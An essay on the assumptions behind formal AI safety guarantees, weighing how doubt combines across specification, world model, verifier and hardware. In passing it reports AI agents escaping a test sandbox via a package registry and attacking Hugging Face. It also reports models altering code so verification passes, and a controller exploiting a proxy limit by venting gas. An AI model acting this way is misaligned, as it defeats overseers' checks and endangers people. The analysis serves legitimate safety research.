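# How the weakest assumption limits an AI safety guarantee: specification, world model, verifier and hardware

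## What a formal safety guarantee takes for granted

A formal safety guarantee for an AI system is a mathematical proof that the system's behaviour, or the effects of that behaviour, will stay within a stated limit. The limit might be that a delivery robot never enters a fenced yard, or that the chance of a grid controller causing a blackout stays below some figure. The technique comes from formal verification, a branch of computer science that dates from the 1960s and that researchers have since used to verify whole compilers and operating-system kernels. Its advantage over testing is that a proof covers every case, not just the ones somebody ran.

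A proof that an AI system is safe assumes that people have correctly written down what "safe" means and accurately described the surroundings in which the system will act. It also assumes that the program checking the proof works and that the physical machine runs the system correctly. The proof doesn't establish any of this, so engineers get a conditional guarantee, meaning a proved statement that the system is safe if certain listed assumptions are true. If these assumptions are like links in a chain, the guarantee can be no stronger than the weakest of them.

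### The guaranteed-safe architecture

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave the idea its usual form for AI. The paper argues that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a safety-critical AI system. It proposes that developers instead supply a quantitative guarantee, built from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions change its surroundings. Formally, it is a function that takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the AI will observe. The set may contain several distributions because the odds are often unknown, and the proof has to hold for all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people in much the same way, with a model that allows for a range of things a person might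 do without trying to predict which.

The *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. It assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pairing of a world model with a policy, the rule the AI uses to choose actions based on what it has observed so far. The number might be the probability that something breaks when that policy runs in that world.

The *verifier* is the algorithm that computes this number or puts bounds on it. If the bounds fall within a range people have agreed to accept, the system qualifies as guaranteed safe. In the best case, the verifier also produces a *proof certificate*, a written proof that anyone can check mechanically. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one. Dalrymple and colleagues put the size of a checking program at a few hundred lines, so it hardly matters whether the proof came from a mathematician or an untrusted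 AI.

The certificate establishes that the policy meets the specification "relative to the world model". Policy, specification and model are all mathematical objects, and the certificate describes only how they relate to one another. It does not establish whether the specification matches anybody's idea of harm, or whether the model resembles the environment where the AI will work.

Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, made the same complaint about ordinary software. He thought "correctness" was a misleading word for what these proofs deliver and wanted his colleagues to say "relative consistency". In one of his examples, a program has to factor a number C, and the specification asks for A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, a program that returns 1 and 14 meets the specification, though nobody wanted that answer. His other example is from October 1960, when the American early-warning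 station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large Soviet missile attack because the rising moon was reflecting its radar signals, which the designers had not foreseen. Smith saw no reason to think that a correctness proof would have revealed the problem, because any such proof would have relied on the same faulty model.

### A valve in a chemical plant

In an invented example, a reaction in a chemical plant vessel gives off gas. An AI controller reads the pressure gauge once a second and decides how far to open a valve that lets the gas out. (Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, from May 2026, includes industrial process control in its list of applications for a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.) The engineers have a certificate stating that, in the model and under this controller, the probability that the pressure passes 10 bar at any time in a 24-hour run is at most one in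 a million.

That guarantee should reassure people at the plant only if four assumptions hold. *Specification adequacy* means that staying under 10 bar is what people in and around the plant mean by safe. The specification is inadequate if the controller can meet the limit by venting toxic gas over the car park. *World-model fidelity* means that the equations allow for everything the vessel, gauge, valve and staff can do that affects safety, including the valve sticking. *Verifier soundness* means that the program that checked the proof accepts only valid proofs of true statements about the model. *Hardware integrity* means that the control computer runs the verified controller as assumed in the proof, even if a memory bit flips or an intruder tampers with the machine. The proof also depends on the compiler, runtime and firmware between the controller and the chip, which together with the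 hardware make up the platform.

With S, W, V and H standing for these four assumptions, the guarantee reads:

$$S \wedge W \wedge V \wedge H \;\Rightarrow\; \Pr(\text{harm}) \le \varepsilon$$

Here ε is one in a million. More work on the proof can reduce only ε. With enough effort the engineers might get it to zero, proving that the modelled pressure never passes 10 bar, but they would learn nothing about the sticking valve. If one of the four assumptions is false, the formula puts no limit on the probability of harm. A plant can still run for years on a wrong model without harm, because a sticking valve matters only when it has to open.

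So the doubt about a link (one minus the probability that the assumption is true) is separate from ε and can be much larger. A footnote in Dalrymple and colleagues supposes that the world model is wrong with probability at most δ at each time step. A policy that provably meets its specification over n steps in the model then meets it in the real world with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. For the valve, one step per second over 24 hours makes n equal to 86,400. With δ at one in a million, the formula gives about 0.92, even with a flawless proof and ε at zero. This is a lower bound, and the true probability may be higher because not every modelling error bursts a vessel. To reduce the remaining 8% to one in a million, δ would have to be about one in 86 billion, or one modelling error in some 2,700 years at one step per second.

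### Where the risk goes

*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) argues that a safety proof moves risk into the specification, the world model, the verifier and the hardware. The paper treats safety as the claim that, for every input and every number of steps, running a program on that input for that many steps produces no violation. Logicians call a "for all" statement like this Π₁. An attacker can refute it with one counterexample, but passing tests can establish it only if the tests are known to cover every case, which they never are for a real system.

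A proof can establish that a program never violates its specification without checking each input. It usually does this with an invariant, which is a property that holds in every starting state, that every step of the program preserves, and that rules out a violation. For a program that controls a pressure relief valve, the invariant might be "the pressure is below 10 bar, and whenever it is above 8 the valve is fully open". If this is true at the start and every step preserves it, the modelled pressure always stays below 10 bar.

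An accepted proof of this kind makes the deployed system safe only on four conditions:

- The verifier must be sound. Otherwise what it accepted may be no proof at all.
- The theory, meaning the axioms and rules in which the proof is written, must be consistent. An inconsistent theory proves everything, false safety claims included.
- The mathematical definitions must be adequate. Otherwise "violation" in the formal text may mean something other than what people had in mind.
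- The schema must be adequate. This is Kang and Kim's term for whatever ties the symbols of the model to facts in the world, for instance which channels of a real machine count as inputs.

The theory used to prove a safety claim of this form only needs to be consistent. Suppose the claim were provable but false. Then a violation would occur on some particular input after a particular number of steps. Checking that violation is a finite computation, so the theory could prove that it occurs. The theory would then prove both the claim and its negation, which a consistent theory cannot do. However, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory with enough arithmetic in it can prove its own consistency. A stronger theory can prove it, but then we need a reason to trust the stronger theory.

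Kang and Kim still think the exchange is worthwhile. Without a proof, people must trust a separate universal claim about each new program, supported only by tests. With a proof, much of what they must trust is shared by many proofs, such as one checker and one theory that logicians have studied for a century. Kang and Kim also count definitions as shareable. That seems generous outside mathematics, because the 10-bar limit applies to only one vessel, whereas all number theorists use the same Riemann zeta function.

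The schema is the part that nobody can share, because it concerns one particular deployed system, and an adversary may go looking for the misfit. Kang and Kim's example is from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was running in an isolated test environment got out through its package registry, and about 700 of them attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's validation had treated the registry as a channel for fetching packages. The real registry could also issue requests to other servers, if an agent knew how to provoke it. A safety proof about the environment as modelled would have been valid, Kang and Kim point out, and the agents would have escaped all the same. Pure mathematics has no such exposure, since nobody deploys the zeta function. (The sceptical reading, that a proof only moves the problem, turns largely on how well anyone can check the schema.)

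### Where to cut the chain

Kang and Kim's four places map unevenly onto the four links. Their verifier and their theory both belong to verifier soundness, because a checker that faithfully implements an inconsistent theory will accept proofs of false statements. Their definitions are the specification. Their schema covers most of the remaining two links, the world model and the hardware. It requires that the deployed system can do nothing the model cannot do, and a sticking valve and a flipped bit in a processor both violate that requirement.

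*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) divides the assumptions more finely. It describes a gate that lets an AI agent's action through only if the agent supplies a proof that the action respects an agreed contract. Its theorem that this protects the world rests on seven named assumptions. *Coverage* requires the model to include every state that the system's records can pass through. *Fidelity* separately requires those records to remain a true description of the world outside. For example, the ledger can show a payment within budget while the service charges an extra fee. *Isolation* requires that the agent has no way to act except through the gate. The coarser scheme would put these three under the world model. *Execution integrity* concerns the platform. If somebody swaps the input after the checker has approved the proof, the guarantee is void even though the checker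 made no mistake.

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) proved that a small software framework for running AI agents emits only permitted actions, whatever the AI requests. They list what one still has to trust. The guarantee doesn't cover bugs in the Python runtime, the operating system or the hardware, which they leave to other defences.

| Link | Kang and Kim | Ciliberto and colleagues | Moon and Varshney |
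|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | mathematical definitions | adequacy | the policy on permitted actions |
| World model | schema | coverage, fidelity, isolation | match between modelled events and real effects |
| Verifier | verifier, consistency of the theory | sound checking | the proof tool Dafny |
| Hardware and platform | schema | execution integrity | Dafny's compiler trusted; runtime, operating system and hardware outside the proof |

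(One of the seven assumptions is missing from the table. It concerns the gate's own control routine, and a proof at startup takes care of it.)

Dalrymple and colleagues describe three main components and mention hardware mostly in passing, noting that attackers have broken formally verified systems through the physical properties of the machines running them. That seems reason enough to treat hardware as a separate assumption. The evidence for it comes from chip engineers, who may know nothing about the chemistry in the vessel. Some cases remain borderline, such as the pressure gauge. It is electronic, but it fits better in the world model because the proof treats its readings as part of the controller's surroundings.

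How finely to divide a guarantee's assumptions is a choice. An entry that combines two assumptions can be no better assured than the weaker one, so a coarse list may hide which assumption is the problem. Dividing the assumptions more finely makes the list longer without adding new ways for the guarantee to fail, so comparing guarantees by counting their assumptions is a mistake.

These assumptions matter more as proofs become easier to produce. In October 2026 OpenAI published more than 700 AI-written mathematical manuscripts, many with machine-checkable versions. Ammann expects that as proof search scales up, trust will concentrate in the specifications and the surrounding assumptions, which people most need to audit.

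Assurance of a link is how well the evidence supports the claim that the assumption is true. If the engineers at the plant have some degree of assurance for each of the four links, they still need to work out how much they have for the guarantee as a whole. They could take the lowest of the four figures or multiply them, and the two results can be far apart. They also need to decide how to report assurance. Dalrymple and colleagues grade the world model, the specification and the verifier on three separate scales, but whoever has to approve the plant will probably want a single grade, and may not be able to tell from it which link is weak.

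## Three meanings of "only as strong as the weakest link"

Whether the engineers at the plant should take the lowest of their four figures or multiply them depends on what the figures measure. The figures might be ranks (such as low, medium and high), the prices an attacker would have to pay to make each assumption false, or the probabilities that the assumptions are true. People say that a guarantee is only as strong as its weakest link in all three cases, but the saying is exactly right only for ranks and prices. With probabilities, the guarantee can be no stronger than its weakest link and is usually weaker.

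### Ranks

In its oldest meaning, the saying is a rule about arguments. Touazi, Cayrol and Dubois report that Theophrastus, a pupil of Aristotle, held that a chain of reasoning is as valid as its weakest link. Later logicians turned this into the maxim that the conclusion always follows the weaker part. If one premise is certain and the other is only plausible, the conclusion is only plausible.

Possibilistic logic, a branch of AI research that attaches a level of certainty to each formula, has a precise version of the rule. As Dubois and Prade, in *40 Years of Research in Possibilistic Logic*, write it, with N for the level of certainty:

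$$N(p)\ge\alpha,\quad N(p\to q)\ge\beta \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; N(q)\ge\min(\alpha,\beta)$$

The minimum comes from how this logic defines certainty. A statement's certainty depends only on the most plausible situation in which it would be false. The less plausible that situation, the more certain the statement. The claim "all four assumptions are true" is false if any one of them is false. If the most plausible failure is a bad specification, the claim is exactly as certain as the claim that the specification is adequate, and the other three assumptions don't affect it.

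The levels only need an order, so they could be letters instead of numbers. A simple way to find the level of a whole guarantee is to remove every premise below some level and check whether the proof still works. If the specification is at level 2 and the other links are at 3 or 4, the proof works when premises below level 2 are removed but fails when those below level 3 are removed, so the guarantee is at level 2.

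Dubois and Prade point out the drawback that a proof with one weak premise gets the same level as a proof with several equally weak premises. The fix they describe is to keep the whole list of levels and compare lists roughly as a dictionary orders words. One guarantee can then rank above another with the same weakest link because its second-weakest link is stronger.

*Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification* (Pollock, 2001) defends taking the minimum, rather than using probability, as a general rule for reasoning. Its weakest-link principle gives the conclusion of a deductive argument the lowest degree of justification found among its premises. Pollock considers 100 independent premises, each with probability 0.99. The probability that all of them are true is only about 0.37, so on the probabilistic view nobody could be justified in using them together. He objects that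 an engineer building a bridge will readily use a hundred independent measurements to work out the size of a girder.

The bridge is a weaker example than it looks, because the engineer doesn't need all hundred measurements to be exactly right. She adds a margin so that the girder will hold even if a few are off. If a single wrong measurement could bring down the bridge, about 63 in every 100 such bridges would be at risk, and engineers would not build that way. Pollock may still be right about when a person is entitled to believe a conclusion, but whoever approves the chemical plant needs to know how often a guarantee like this one turns out to rest on a false assumption.

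### The price of an attack

In computer security, the weakest link is the cheapest way to attack a system. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) proposed drawing an attacker's goal at the top of a diagram, with the ways of reaching it branching out below. To open a safe, the attacker can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or arrange beforehand for somebody to install it badly. The attacker needs only one of these, so the cost of opening the safe is the cost of the cheapest one. Some routes require several steps, such as listening in on the owner and also getting the owner to say the combination aloud, and the cost of such a route is the sum of the costs of its steps.

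The minimum is exact here because an attacker needs only one way in. In one of Schneier's examples, the cheapest way to open a safe without special equipment is to bribe the person who knows the combination, which costs $20,000. He then supposes that the owner pays this person more, so that the bribe would have to be $80,000. The cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, the price of hiring thugs, so raising the bribe above $60,000 adds no security.

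Schneier made the same point about PGP, a program for encrypting e-mail. Its users worried about whether their keys should be 1,024 or 2,048 bits long, but an attacker can install a program that records what the victim types, which is much easier than breaking a key of either length.

For the plant, suppose that an intruder could falsify the gauge readings for $20,000, tamper with the control computer for $100,000, bribe an engineer to loosen the specification for $150,000, or exploit a bug in the proof checker for $500,000. (These figures are invented.) Defeating the guarantee then costs $20,000. Improving the checker doesn't change that, while protecting the gauge helps until falsifying its readings costs $100,000. The lowest cost also depends on the attacker, since an employee with a key to the control room faces different costs from a stranger on the internet. Attack costs are of no use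 for faults that nobody has to cause, such as a valve that sticks by itself.

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian imagined people building a wall around a city. The city's safety might depend on their total effort, on the lowest point of the wall or, if there are several walls, on the highest one. For the lowest-point case, he wrote the chance of a successful defence as P(min(x₁, x₂)), where x₁ and x₂ are the efforts of two builders and P is an increasing function. The minimum is taken over the efforts, not over two probabilities.

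Varian also worked out that each builder would match the one who has least to gain relative to the effort the work takes, because nobody gains by building higher than the lowest stretch. Managers who judged the plant's guarantee only by its lowest grade would create the same incentive, because the teams responsible for the other three links would have no reason to do better than the worst one.

He also found that such a system becomes less reliable as more builders with different costs join, because a bigger group is more likely to include someone worse than all the others. If the builders are identical, their number makes no difference. With probabilities, however, adding a link as good as the existing ones still makes it less likely that every link holds.

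### Probabilities

Engineers seem to have learned this from missiles. MacTutor's *A brief history of reliability* describes reports after the Second World War that the first ten German V-1s all failed, either exploding on the launching pad or falling into the English Channel. The mathematician Robert Lusser, who came in as a consultant, worked out that when a system needs every component, its reliability is the product of the components' reliabilities, under certain assumptions. According to a textbook passage on the website Technocrazed, which cites the reliability engineer Igor Bazovsky, the designers had earlier recognized correctly that the system could be no more reliable than its least reliable component. They wrongly concluded that it would be exactly that reliable, but stronger components sometimes failed while the weakest one survived. They then tried the average of the components'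 reliabilities, which was an even worse estimate.

The correct limits are easy to derive. Let pᵢ be the probability that assumption i is true, and let dᵢ = 1 − pᵢ be the doubt about it. All four assumptions can be true only if the specification is adequate, so the chance that all are true is at most the chance that the specification is adequate. The same goes for the other three, so the smallest of the four probabilities is an upper bound. For the lower bound, consider the chance that at least one assumption is false. It can't be more than the sum of the four doubts, because adding them up counts any case with two false assumptions twice. Therefore:

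$$1-\sum_i d_i \;\le\; P(\text{all true}) \;\le\; \min_i p_i$$

This holds however the assumptions are related. The chance equals the lower bound if no two assumptions can be false together. It equals the upper bound if the stronger assumptions are false only when the weakest is also false. If the assumptions are independent, the chance is the product of the four probabilities, which lies between the bounds.

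Suppose the engineers assign a probability of 0.90 to the specification, 0.95 to the world model, 0.999 to the verifier and 0.99 to the hardware. These figures and the changes to them in the table are invented. The doubts add up to 0.161.

| Links | One minus the sum of doubts | Product | Smallest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four links as given | 0.839 | 0.846 | 0.90 |
| With a perfect verifier | 0.840 | 0.846 | 0.90 |
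| With the specification at 0.95 | 0.889 | 0.893 | 0.95 |
| With the specification split into two parts at 0.949 | 0.837 | 0.846 | 0.949 |
| Twenty links at 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.99 |

Making the verifier perfect raises the product by less than 0.001, while halving the doubt about the specification raises it to 0.893. Removing the same amount of doubt helps only slightly more at the weakest link. Removing one percentage point adds about 0.94 of a point to the product if it comes from the specification, and would add about 0.85 if it came from the verifier. Improving the verifier helps so little because it has only a tenth of a point of doubt left to remove.

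So starting with a stronger link can make sense if that link is easy to improve. Removing all doubt about the hardware raises the product to 0.854, nearly the same as the 0.855 reached by raising the specification from 0.90 to 0.91. If the four figures were ranks or attack costs, the work on the hardware would be wasted.

Twenty links at 0.99 are less likely to all be true than a single link at 0.90, and eleven are enough for this to hold. Rating each guarantee by its lowest figure alone would put the twenty links far higher. In general, the doubt about a whole guarantee is at least as large as the largest single doubt and at most as large as the sum of the doubts. The weakest link therefore gives nearly the right answer when one doubt is much bigger than all the others together. It gives a very wrong answer when there are many doubts of about the same size, as with the twenty links, where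 the largest single doubt is 0.01 and the doubt about the whole is about 0.18.

### Splitting a link

A good rule should give the same answer when someone merely splits an assumption into parts. Ranks meet this requirement. Suppose the world model is graded medium, and the engineers split it, as Ciliberto and colleagues do, into coverage, fidelity and isolation. If the grading is consistent, the lowest grade among the parts is medium, so the overall grade stays the same. Attack costs also meet the requirement, because the cheapest way to defeat any of the parts is the cheapest way to defeat the model.

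Splitting an assumption into several claims doesn't change the product if the probabilities are adjusted to match. The specification at 0.90 might consist of two independent claims, that 10 bar is the right limit and that nothing except pressure can hurt anybody. If each has a probability of 0.949, they multiply back to 0.90, and the product for the whole guarantee is still 0.846. But the smallest probability has risen from 0.90 to 0.949, although nothing at the plant has changed. It is still an upper bound on the product, but a looser one. Anybody who reported the smallest probability as the strength of the guarantee could therefore make the guarantee look as strong as they liked by splitting every assumption into small enough claims.

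The product is misleading if people split an assumption into parts without adjusting the probabilities. If the engineers split the world model into three parts and give each part the 0.95 they had given the whole, the probability for the model drops to 0.857 and the probability for the guarantee to 0.763. A more careful list of assumptions would then make the plant look less trustworthy.

### How much a doubtful proof can show

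The figure of 0.846 is the probability that the guarantee applies. It doesn't mean that the vessel has a 15% chance of bursting, because a plant can be safe without a guarantee. A weak link limits what the argument can show about the plant but doesn't determine how safe the plant is.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what this means for very small risks. A safety report gives the risk of a catastrophe, r, on the condition that its own argument is sound, while everybody else wants to know the risk whether or not the argument is sound. If q is the chance that the argument is flawed, and s is the chance of a catastrophe when it is, then:

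$$P(\text{catastrophe})=(1-q)\,r+q\,s$$

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A careful reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the report's argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of a catastrophe if it is. The risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's estimate. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed, so it would still be one in a million if the report had estimated zero.

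Suppose that before there was any proof, experience with similar vessels suggested that the pressure at the plant would pass 10 bar in one 24-hour run out of 10,000, and that this is still the best estimate if one of the assumptions is false. With the product at 0.846 and a proved risk of one in a million, the total risk is about 16 in a million, roughly a sixth of the original estimate. Reducing the proved risk to zero would lower the total only to about 15 in a million. With this much doubt about the assumptions, no proof can reduce the estimated risk by more than a factor of about 6.5.

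If the engineers have no such experience to fall back on, they have to allow for the worst:

$$P(\text{harm}) \;\le\; \varepsilon+\sum_i d_i$$

For the plant this comes to about 0.161, which is true and almost useless. The gap between 0.161 and 16 in a million depends entirely on how dangerous the plant is when an assumption is false. Ord and colleagues consider this the harder of the two unknowns to estimate. (It is often low, because many links can fail without causing harm.)

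Ord and colleagues had better evidence on how often arguments are flawed. They cited an analysis of medical journals which estimated that between one paper in 1,000 and one in 100 would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The true rate of serious flaws is presumably higher, because many flawed papers are never retracted. They also looked at hospitals, where about 1 to 2% of drug administrations involve a dose error. People who assess catastrophic risks probably calculate more carefully than that, but Ord and colleagues doubted that they are many orders of magnitude better, and thought one error per thousand simple calculations was a reasonable guess.

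Their main example is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator at Brookhaven in the United States. Some people feared that it might create a kind of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. A key analysis in the collider's safety report put this risk below two in a billion per year. The analysis needed around 30 steps. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere would be 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

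The safety case was flawed because it relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind for billions of years. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so they would observe this even if such disasters were common. Tegmark and Bostrom noticed the flaw in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. They corrected for it and put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year. The safety case had contained a broken link all that time, but as far as anyone can tell, this put nobody in more danger.

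Ord and colleagues divide a safety argument into a theory, a model and a calculation. The calculation corresponds roughly to what a verifier checks, and the theory and model together correspond roughly to the world model. Nothing in their division corresponds to the specification, presumably because nobody disputes that destroying the Earth counts as harm. They multiply the probability that the theory is adequate by the probability that the model is adequate *given* an adequate theory, so they don't have to assume that the two are independent. The plant's engineers could do the same with their four links if they could estimate the conditional probabilities.

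Doubt about the report's argument will almost always raise its risk estimate, because nearly any risk assigned to the case where the argument is flawed will be higher than one in a billion. If the estimate were 50%, doubt could just as well lower it. Ord and colleagues also answer the objection that nothing could ever be shown to be safe if every argument might be flawed. They reply that a second, independent argument reduces the doubt, even if it never removes it. They also applied the reasoning to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take safety reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion estimate becomes about one in ten million.

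### Numbers in an assurance case

Safety engineers write assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, with evidence for each claim. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) proposed a stricter way of building these. They want each step to be deductive, so that the smaller claims together entail the larger one, and engineers to search actively for anything that might defeat the argument. They describe confidence as a "weakest link" phenomenon and advise having about the same high level of confidence in every claim.

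Yet they don't take the minimum when they calculate confidence. If the steps are deductive and the claims independent, they multiply their confidence in each claim. For steps that aren't deductive, they use the sum of doubts as a cautious limit. For confidence expressed in words, they suggest that 15 to 25 claims rated "high" might combine into a "medium". Under the minimum rule, any number of "high" claims would still combine into a "high".

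The remark about the weakest link makes more sense as advice on where to work, though the arithmetic supports it only slightly. Spreading the plant's total doubt of 0.161 evenly over the four links would raise the product only from 0.846 to 0.848. The better reason for the advice is that the first few points of doubt about anything tend to be the easiest to remove, and a neglected link still has all of them.

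*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) tries the method on part of an argument that an advanced AI model would not create unacceptable cyber risk. This part claims that if someone used the model for a new kind of attack, the developer would detect the attack and take the model offline within seven days. That rests on three claims: monitoring will detect the attack within one day, staff will update the safety case within another five, and the model will be offline a day after that.

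For illustration, they assumed that the evidence supports these three claims with probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, whose product is 0.43. Including the probabilities of the four side-claims that justify the steps of the reasoning lowers the product to 0.2. The sum of doubts is more than 1, so the lower bound is negative and Barrett and colleagues round it up to zero. A decision-maker learns nothing from a lower bound of zero, since every probability is at least zero, so the claim could still be true.

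They then asked how good the seven components would have to be for 95% confidence in this one part. If all seven are equal, each needs about 99.3%, whichever method one uses. The two methods agree because they differ only in how they treat cases where two things are wrong at once, and such cases are very rare when each doubt is small. (Barrett and colleagues write that adding the doubts is exact when they are independent. It is exact only when no two of the claims can be false together. Two independent doubts of 10% make a combined doubt of 19%, not 20%.)

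Barrett and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to reach 99.3% confidence in any of these claims, though they did not measure anyone's actual confidence. The part they studied belongs to a much larger safety case. They also had reservations about the calculation. The claims aren't independent, because the same budget and people might be behind all three activities. And the argument doesn't strictly need each deadline to be met, because if staff update the safety case in two days, there are three days to spare for taking the model offline.

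Another problem is that adding a claim can only lower the result, so a thorough safety case with many small steps scores worse than a sketchy one. The plant's guarantee fell for this reason when the engineers split the world model without adjusting their figures. Barrett and colleagues report that Bloomfield and Rushby would let assessors raise the result by hand to compensate. This could produce a more sensible number, but the number would reflect the assessor's own judgement rather than the calculation.

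### Can anyone trust the numbers?

Graydon and Holloway made the best-known attack on such calculations. According to Bloomfield and Rushby's summary, they examined 12 proposals for putting a probability on confidence in an assurance argument. Five used Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how probabilities depend on one another. Another five used Dempster–Shafer theory or something similar, which separates disbelief from lack of evidence. The remaining two used other methods. Graydon and Holloway made slight changes to the proposals' own examples and were able to get implausible results from all 12 methods.

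Bloomfield and Rushby reply that theirs is a much simpler case, because they check the logic of the argument separately before assigning any numbers and then only need to multiply. This seems a fair defence of the arithmetic, but it doesn't make the input probabilities any easier to establish. It is hard to think of an experiment that would show the probability for the plant's specification to be 0.90 rather than 0.97. According to Barrett and colleagues, Bloomfield and Rushby themselves came to think that reliable absolute figures may often be unattainable and that people should use the method mainly for less critical systems, which are the ones where a figure matters least.

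Researchers also disagree about how to combine confidence in several claims. Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche (2015), in *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment*, found that when all the claims are needed, some earlier authors had used a strict logical "and", some a weighted average, and some a softened "and" in which one failed claim doesn't bring confidence to zero. After running simulations, they devised their own softened "and" because it gave the trends they thought appropriate. That is reasonable for a tool meant to find weak spots, as theirs was, but its output is not the probability that all the claims are true. An equally weighted average of the plant's four figures is 0.96, but the chance that all four assumptions are true cannot be above 0.90. Using the average as that chance repeats the missile engineers' second mistake.

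A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, divide each opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. With their usual settings, eight favourable observations and no unfavourable ones give a probability of 0.90 and an uncertainty of 0.2. With 899 favourable and 99 unfavourable observations, the probability is still 0.90, but the uncertainty is 0.002. They multiply opinions about separate claims that are all needed, and use a different operation to combine several pieces of evidence for the same claim. This improves on a single probability when there are observations to count, but for a specification it isn't obvious what a favourable observation would be.

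Some engineers avoid probabilities. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a measure from Goodenough and colleagues in which 7|10 means the engineers have listed ten reasons for doubt and resolved seven of them. But the method doesn't define how much confidence should rise with each resolved doubt, so engineers can't use it to tell whether 7|10 for the specification is better or worse than 3|4 for the world model.

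Rough figures are still enough for some decisions. If the doubt about the specification is above a few per cent and the doubt about the verifier is below a tenth of one per cent, a better verifier will make no noticeable difference. The engineers most need to know whether the doubt about the specification is closer to 1% or to 10%, and to find out they have to look at how specifications have gone wrong.

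## Whether the specification says what was meant

A safety specification is adequate if every behaviour it permits in the intended use is one that people would call safe. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, give a more general definition for programs. Let M be the set of input and output pairs that people would accept, and F the set that the formal specification accepts. The specification is faithful if

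$$F = M$$

If F contains pairs outside M, the specification is too weak, and a verifier may certify a wrong program. A correct program may fail to verify if the specification is too strict, meaning that F leaves out pairs that belong to M. Weakness is the more serious fault for a safety guarantee. An overly strict pressure limit, such as 9 bar when 10 would be safe, reduces the plant's production but doesn't hurt anyone.

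One example is a program that looks up a number in a sorted list and returns the first position where it occurs, or −1 if it is absent. In the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, counting from zero, the first 20 is at position 1. A specification that only requires the returned position to hold a 20 is too weak, because it also accepts position 3. If the specification leaves out the −1, it is too strict, because it rejects the right answer for 24.

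Adequacy is different from correctness and from consistency. A program is correct if it meets its specification, so a program that returns position 3 is correct relative to the weak specification. A specification is consistent if its requirements don't contradict one another, so that some program could meet them all. The weak specification is consistent, but the one without the −1 isn't, because no return value for 24 would satisfy it. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) found that only a small fraction of the specifications AI models wrote were logically inconsistent, though the models struggled to write ones sufficient for the verifier to complete a proof.

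No proof can establish that a specification says what people meant, because what they meant is not a formal object. The plant's engineers could write the specification again in another formal language and prove that the two versions agree, but they would then have to ask whether the second version says what they meant.

Proofs can still establish narrower properties of a specification. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) calls a specification strong if it allows exactly one output for every valid input, and weak if it allows more than one for some input. The paper's tool can often show which it is, but neither property makes a specification adequate. The plant's 10-bar limit is weak and ought to be, because many different controllers could keep the pressure down safely. A specification that requires the valve to stay shut at all times is strong, but a controller that met it would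 burst the vessel.

### How specifications fail

Specifications go wrong in several ways:

- *The property holds vacuously.* "Whenever the alarm sounds, the valve opens within two seconds" is true of a controller that never sounds the alarm. In software, the extreme case is a specification that promises only "true", which every program satisfies.
- *A case is missing.* Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Harness*, show an AI-written specification for a program that swaps upper-case and lower-case letters. It covers only lower-case input, and even there it only requires the result to be some capital letter. The verifier accepted it, and would also accept a program that turns every letter into Q.
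- *A definition is wrong.* Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog about the proof language Lean, gives a version for "natural numbers" instead. In Lean these include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so his version is false.
- *A proxy comes apart from harm.* The plant's specification limits pressure because high pressure usually comes before injuries. A human designer who kept the pressure under 10 bar would hardly think of venting toxic gas over the car park. An AI that searches thousands of policies for the cheapest one under the limit has no reason to avoid it, if the other outlet has a filter that costs money to replace.

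AI models have exploited a proxy in verification. Misu and colleagues compared methods that ask models to add specifications to Java programs and count the verifier's acceptance as success. In 840 of the 14,936 accepted results, the model had also changed the program, and in 657 of these it had changed the body of the method it was supposed to describe.

A mistake that makes the claim too strong is easier to notice than one that makes it too weak, because the proof usually fails, as any proof of Buzzard's false version would. Weakening the claim only makes the proof easier. But a failed proof is hard to interpret. According to *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026), the cause may be an error in the specification, a limitation of the prover, or a proof that is too hard to find. An engineer whose proof keeps failing will be tempted to relax the specification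 until the proof succeeds, and the verifier won't detect whether she has relaxed it too far.

### Theorems that passed every checker

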